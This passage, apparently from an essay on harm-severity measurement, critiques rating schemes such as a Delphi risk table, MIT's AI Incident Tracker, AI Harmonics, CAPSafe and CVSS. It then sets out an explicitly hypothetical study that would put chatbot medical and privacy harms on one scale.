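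The table also implies a dollar value for a human life, which differs between levels. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at a hundred casualties or $100 million, so if casualties are deaths, each is worth $1 million. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. In the pilot version, level 5 started at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The researchers raised the threshold because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. This is a sensible reason not to call such losses catastrophic, but it is unrelated to how bad they are compared with deaths. The change also left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

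In the example of medical and privacy harms, an overdose that the patient survives (M3) would be at level 2 because it is a serious injury without a death. A leaked home address (P2) would also be at level 2, which includes leaks of identifiable data affecting up to 1,000 people. The leak to a violent ex-partner (P3) would be at the same level unless he uses the address to attack someone. The table was built for harms to society, and its levels are too wide to separate harms to individuals that judges can easily tell apart.

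The average severity of each risk, from 1 to 5, treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk with a 50% chance of level 1 and a 50% chance of level 5 has an average of 3, the same as a risk that is certain to be at level 3. But the first would cause at least 500,000 deaths on average, and the second at most 99. In the results, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest average, 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6%. Saeri and colleagues report the whole distribution for every risk, which is much more useful than the average.

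Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The table links these overlapping panels. Every expert also chose their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks across all fields. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but only twentieth by average severity. The researchers suggest that experts may overestimate conspicuous risks outside their own fields, or may care about things that the table leaves out. The vote can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that linking the panels differently can change the order considerably.

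MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also uses five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, but a language model assigns them from reports of real incidents. The tracker has 13 categories of harm. Ten come from the same research centre's work as the Delphi table, and the tracker's makers added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge, and child sexual exploitation. According to MIT, the language model's ratings agree with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other. This is evidence that the model applies the descriptions of the levels as a person would, but not that level 3 for psychological harm is as bad as level 3 for financial loss. The model and the experts use the same descriptions, so if those describe different severities at the same level, both sets of ratings will have the same error.

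The lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an evaluator can't tell a small harm from none. Even a modest weight on the lowest level would add up over thousands of harmless incidents.

### Severity from order alone

To avoid arbitrary numbers, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses only a ranking of severity. It draws on 816 annotations from a public collection of AI incidents. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it. The paper ranks nine groups of victims by severity, with artists at the bottom, the general public at the top, and vulnerable groups third from the top. It presents this ranking as an illustration that users can replace.

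Severity therefore depends on who is harmed, not on what happens to them. If a chatbot's user takes an overdose, the harm ranks the same as if they had only worried needlessly.

To score a type of harm, the researchers plot the share of its victims against the ranks, spaced equally from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve. With nine groups, this works out as

score = (average rank of the victims − ½) / 9

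Political and economic harm had the highest score, 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.1.

As the researchers point out, giving the general public a severity of 10 instead of 9 wouldn't change the result, but only because the formula replaces any severities with the ranks 1 to 9. Averaging these ranks assumes equal steps between them, just like averaging the levels of the Delphi table. Suppose half the victims of one type of harm are artists (rank 1) and half are the general public (rank 9), while all the victims of another type are workers (rank 5). Both types score 0.5, but the order of the groups doesn't determine which type is worse. The first is worse if harm to the general public is vastly worse than harm to any other group, and the second is worse if workers and everyone ranked above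 them suffer about equally.

An order is enough to compare two types of harm in one situation. For every point in the order, the share of victims harmed more severely than that point must be at least as large for the first type as for the second, and for some point it must be larger. The first type is then worse on average, however far apart the points are in severity. An evaluator could report the comparisons that meet this condition and leave the rest open.

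Vei and colleagues tested the effect of the order by swapping neighbouring groups up to five times. The ranking of the harm types hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But if the groups could go in any order, the score for political and economic harm could be anything from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the original order would lower that score from 0.85 to 0.15 and make this the least severe type. Like the search behind the NOHARM multipliers, the swaps show only that small changes don't matter, so a user still needs a good reason for the starting order.

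### Comparing answers and hazards

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students judge three small language models' answers to the same 984 prompts. For each prompt, the students gave 0 to any answer that wasn't harmful and ranked the rest, with the highest number for the most harmful.

The researchers explain that the numbers mean different things for different prompts. The mildest of three harmful answers gets a 1, but so does an answer that is the only harmful one. For example, a death threat gets a 1 if it is the only harmful answer to its prompt, while the most vulgar of three vulgar jokes answering another prompt gets a 3. The researchers therefore avoided ordinary correlations when they measured agreement between judges, but they still averaged the numbers over all the prompts. The three models' averages were 1.01 for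 both Mistral and MPT and 0.80 for StableLM.

Two of their other results don't have this problem. The students found 58% of Mistral's answers harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's. Whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on the answers next to it, so the same threshold applies to every prompt. StableLM also did best in head-to-head comparisons, which are between answers to the same prompt and so don't need a common scale across prompts. But these results only measure how often a model gives a harmful answer or a worse answer than another model, not how harmful or how much worse the answers are, so a model could narrowly lose most comparisons and still cause less harm in total.

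*CAPSafe*, a safety benchmark for household robots, covers 41 hazards of five kinds, including fire, injury and poor hygiene. Two language models each scored every hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores and divided them into four levels. The difference in severity between fire and hygiene hazards therefore depends on how those models used the scale. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

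The human check on 30 pairs provides some evidence, since the researchers sampled hazards at random from different levels and some pairs probably compared different kinds. Agreement on 28 of 30 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98%, and there were only five pairs for each combination of levels. A third language model compared every pair of hazards from different levels, and its judgements matched the levels 84% of the time. These checks test only the order of the levels, which is enough for reporting how often robots recognise hazards at each level, as the benchmark does, but not for adding up the harm a robot causes.

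### Scores for software vulnerabilities

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws in their software to fix first. In version 3, an equation turns eight properties of a flaw into a score out of 10. Some describe the damage an attacker could do and others describe how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, so the score mixes severity with something close to probability.

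*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains where the equation came from. The committee that maintains CVSS described real flaws by their properties and sorted them into five levels, from low to critical. The members gave each level a target range of scores, then looked for an equation that put each flaw in its range. They also checked some of the scores it gave to other combinations of properties. There are 2,592 possible combinations in all. The target ranges fix both the zero and the unit of the scale, so a one-point difference has whatever meaning the committee gave it when choosing the ranges.

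Critics found the equation hard to justify, partly because the committee hadn't published the data behind it. Mell and colleagues therefore tested it against new judgements. Twelve experts from the committee each evaluated 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the American national database. Software recorded each expert's opinions as a network of constraints on the scores, and a voting procedure merged the twelve networks. The researchers then found the set of scores closest to the official ones that met all the merged constraints. The official scores differed from this set by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Leaving out one expert at a time barely changed the average difference.

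Every expert evaluated all 66 types together, so there are no separate contexts with free offsets, which is an advantage over schemes that judge each kind of harm separately. The researchers measured the distance from the official scores to the closest set of scores that meets the constraints, but many sets can meet them. If a constraint requires only that one flaw be worse than another, scores of 9 and 3 meet it, and so do 9 and 8.9. The test therefore shows that the official scores nearly fit the experts' opinions, but scores with quite different gaps might fit them too. The researchers chose experts from the committee that maintains the system because they wanted to know whether the equation reflects its maintainers' views. The test doesn't show whether the scores match the harm that flaws cause.

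### A study that would link medicine and privacy

An evaluator could compare the two chatbot versions in the running example better than these schemes do. Version A makes 3 dosing errors and leaks 10 home addresses, while version B makes 5 dosing errors and leaks 4 addresses. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every dosing error leads to an overdose (M3) and every leak lets a stranger learn a home address (P2). The study below and all its results are invented for illustration.

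The evaluator first extends each list to five harms in small steps of severity. To match an overdose, the evaluator adds a harm worse than P3 to the privacy list, such as an attack by an ex-partner who finds the victim. Each description covers one victim and says what happened, how long it lasted and whether the person recovered. Doctors and people who support stalking victims check the descriptions, but the same 300 members of the public judge both lists, answering 40 questions each.

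| Type of question | Questions per judge | What the answers are for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs within medicine or within privacy | 14 | gaps within each context |
| Cross-context pairs | 10 | offset and ratio of the units |
| Repeats of earlier questions | 6 | separating wavering from disagreement |
| One overdose or *n* delayed treatments | 4 | turning scores into weights |
| Cross-context pairs left out of the fit | 6 | testing the joined scale |

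After a small pilot, most of the cross-context questions use pairs that split the judges nearly evenly. Some of these pairs come from each end of the lists, so that the answers can be used to estimate the ratio of the units as well as the offset. Half the judges see a second wording of every cross-context question, to check whether the offset depends on the wording.

Judges answer the repeated questions late in the session, with the two harms in the opposite order. If hardly any judges change their answers on a pair that splits the panel, most of the split reflects stable differences of opinion, and the evaluator should report the main groups' views separately as well as the pooled result.

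Suppose the links confirm the earlier matches between medicine and privacy. Suppose also that *n* varies at random from 2 to 1,000 in the trade-off questions, and that the judges split evenly when *n* is 10. An overdose is then ten times as bad as a delayed treatment (M2), as in the earlier example of weights anchored to death. If weights grow exponentially with scores, an overdose is again about 32 times as bad as a leaked home address.

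If the share of judges who choose the overdose hardly changes between 2 and 1,000 delays, the trade-off has failed, as it did in the European disability survey. The evaluator would still have a joined scale that shows which harms are worse, but shouldn't publish weights.

#### Testing the scale on new votes

The main test is how well the scale predicts votes on the six pairs left out of the fit. These should be pairs whose predicted votes lie between 25% and 75%, because almost any scale can predict that an overdose is worse than a leaked email address. With 300 votes on each pair, chance will rarely move a result by more than 6 percentage points. If the scale predicts that 25% of judges will choose needless worry (M1) as worse than a leaked home address, and 45% do, then one of those scores or the link between the contexts is wrong. The evaluator should also compare the predictions with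 those of a simpler scale that gives both lists the same average. If the joined scale does no better, the cross-context questions have added nothing useful.

These votes can't test the exponential curve, so the evaluator should also hold out one trade-off between one overdose and different numbers of leaked home addresses. The judges should split evenly at about 32 leaks. If they split evenly at 3 instead, the curve or the links must be wrong.

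That last question would be enough for someone who cares only about these two harms. The other questions are worth asking when there are many harms, because putting ten harms on one scale by trade-offs alone would take at least nine trade-offs, and people find these much harder than choosing the worse of two harms.

#### Reporting a range of weights

The figure of 32 combines several uncertain estimates. To see how much it could vary, the evaluator draws 300 judges from the panel at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates everything from the scores to the final ratio. Suppose the evaluator does this a thousand times, tries other plausible curves, and finds that ratios from 15 to 70 are consistent with the data. A third version of the chatbot, C, makes 2 dosing errors and leaks 40 addresses.

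| Versions compared | Ratio at which they do equal harm | Result for ratios from 15 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | B is worse |
| B and C | 12 | B is worse |
| A and C | 30 | undecided |

The evaluator can report that B does the most harm. The study can't rank A and C, because A does less harm than C if an overdose is 15 times as bad as a leaked address, but more if it is 70 times as bad. Some judges will have said that no number of milder harms could outweigh an overdose. If they also think that no number of leaked addresses could, they will prefer C, which causes the fewest overdoses, and they will also put B last.
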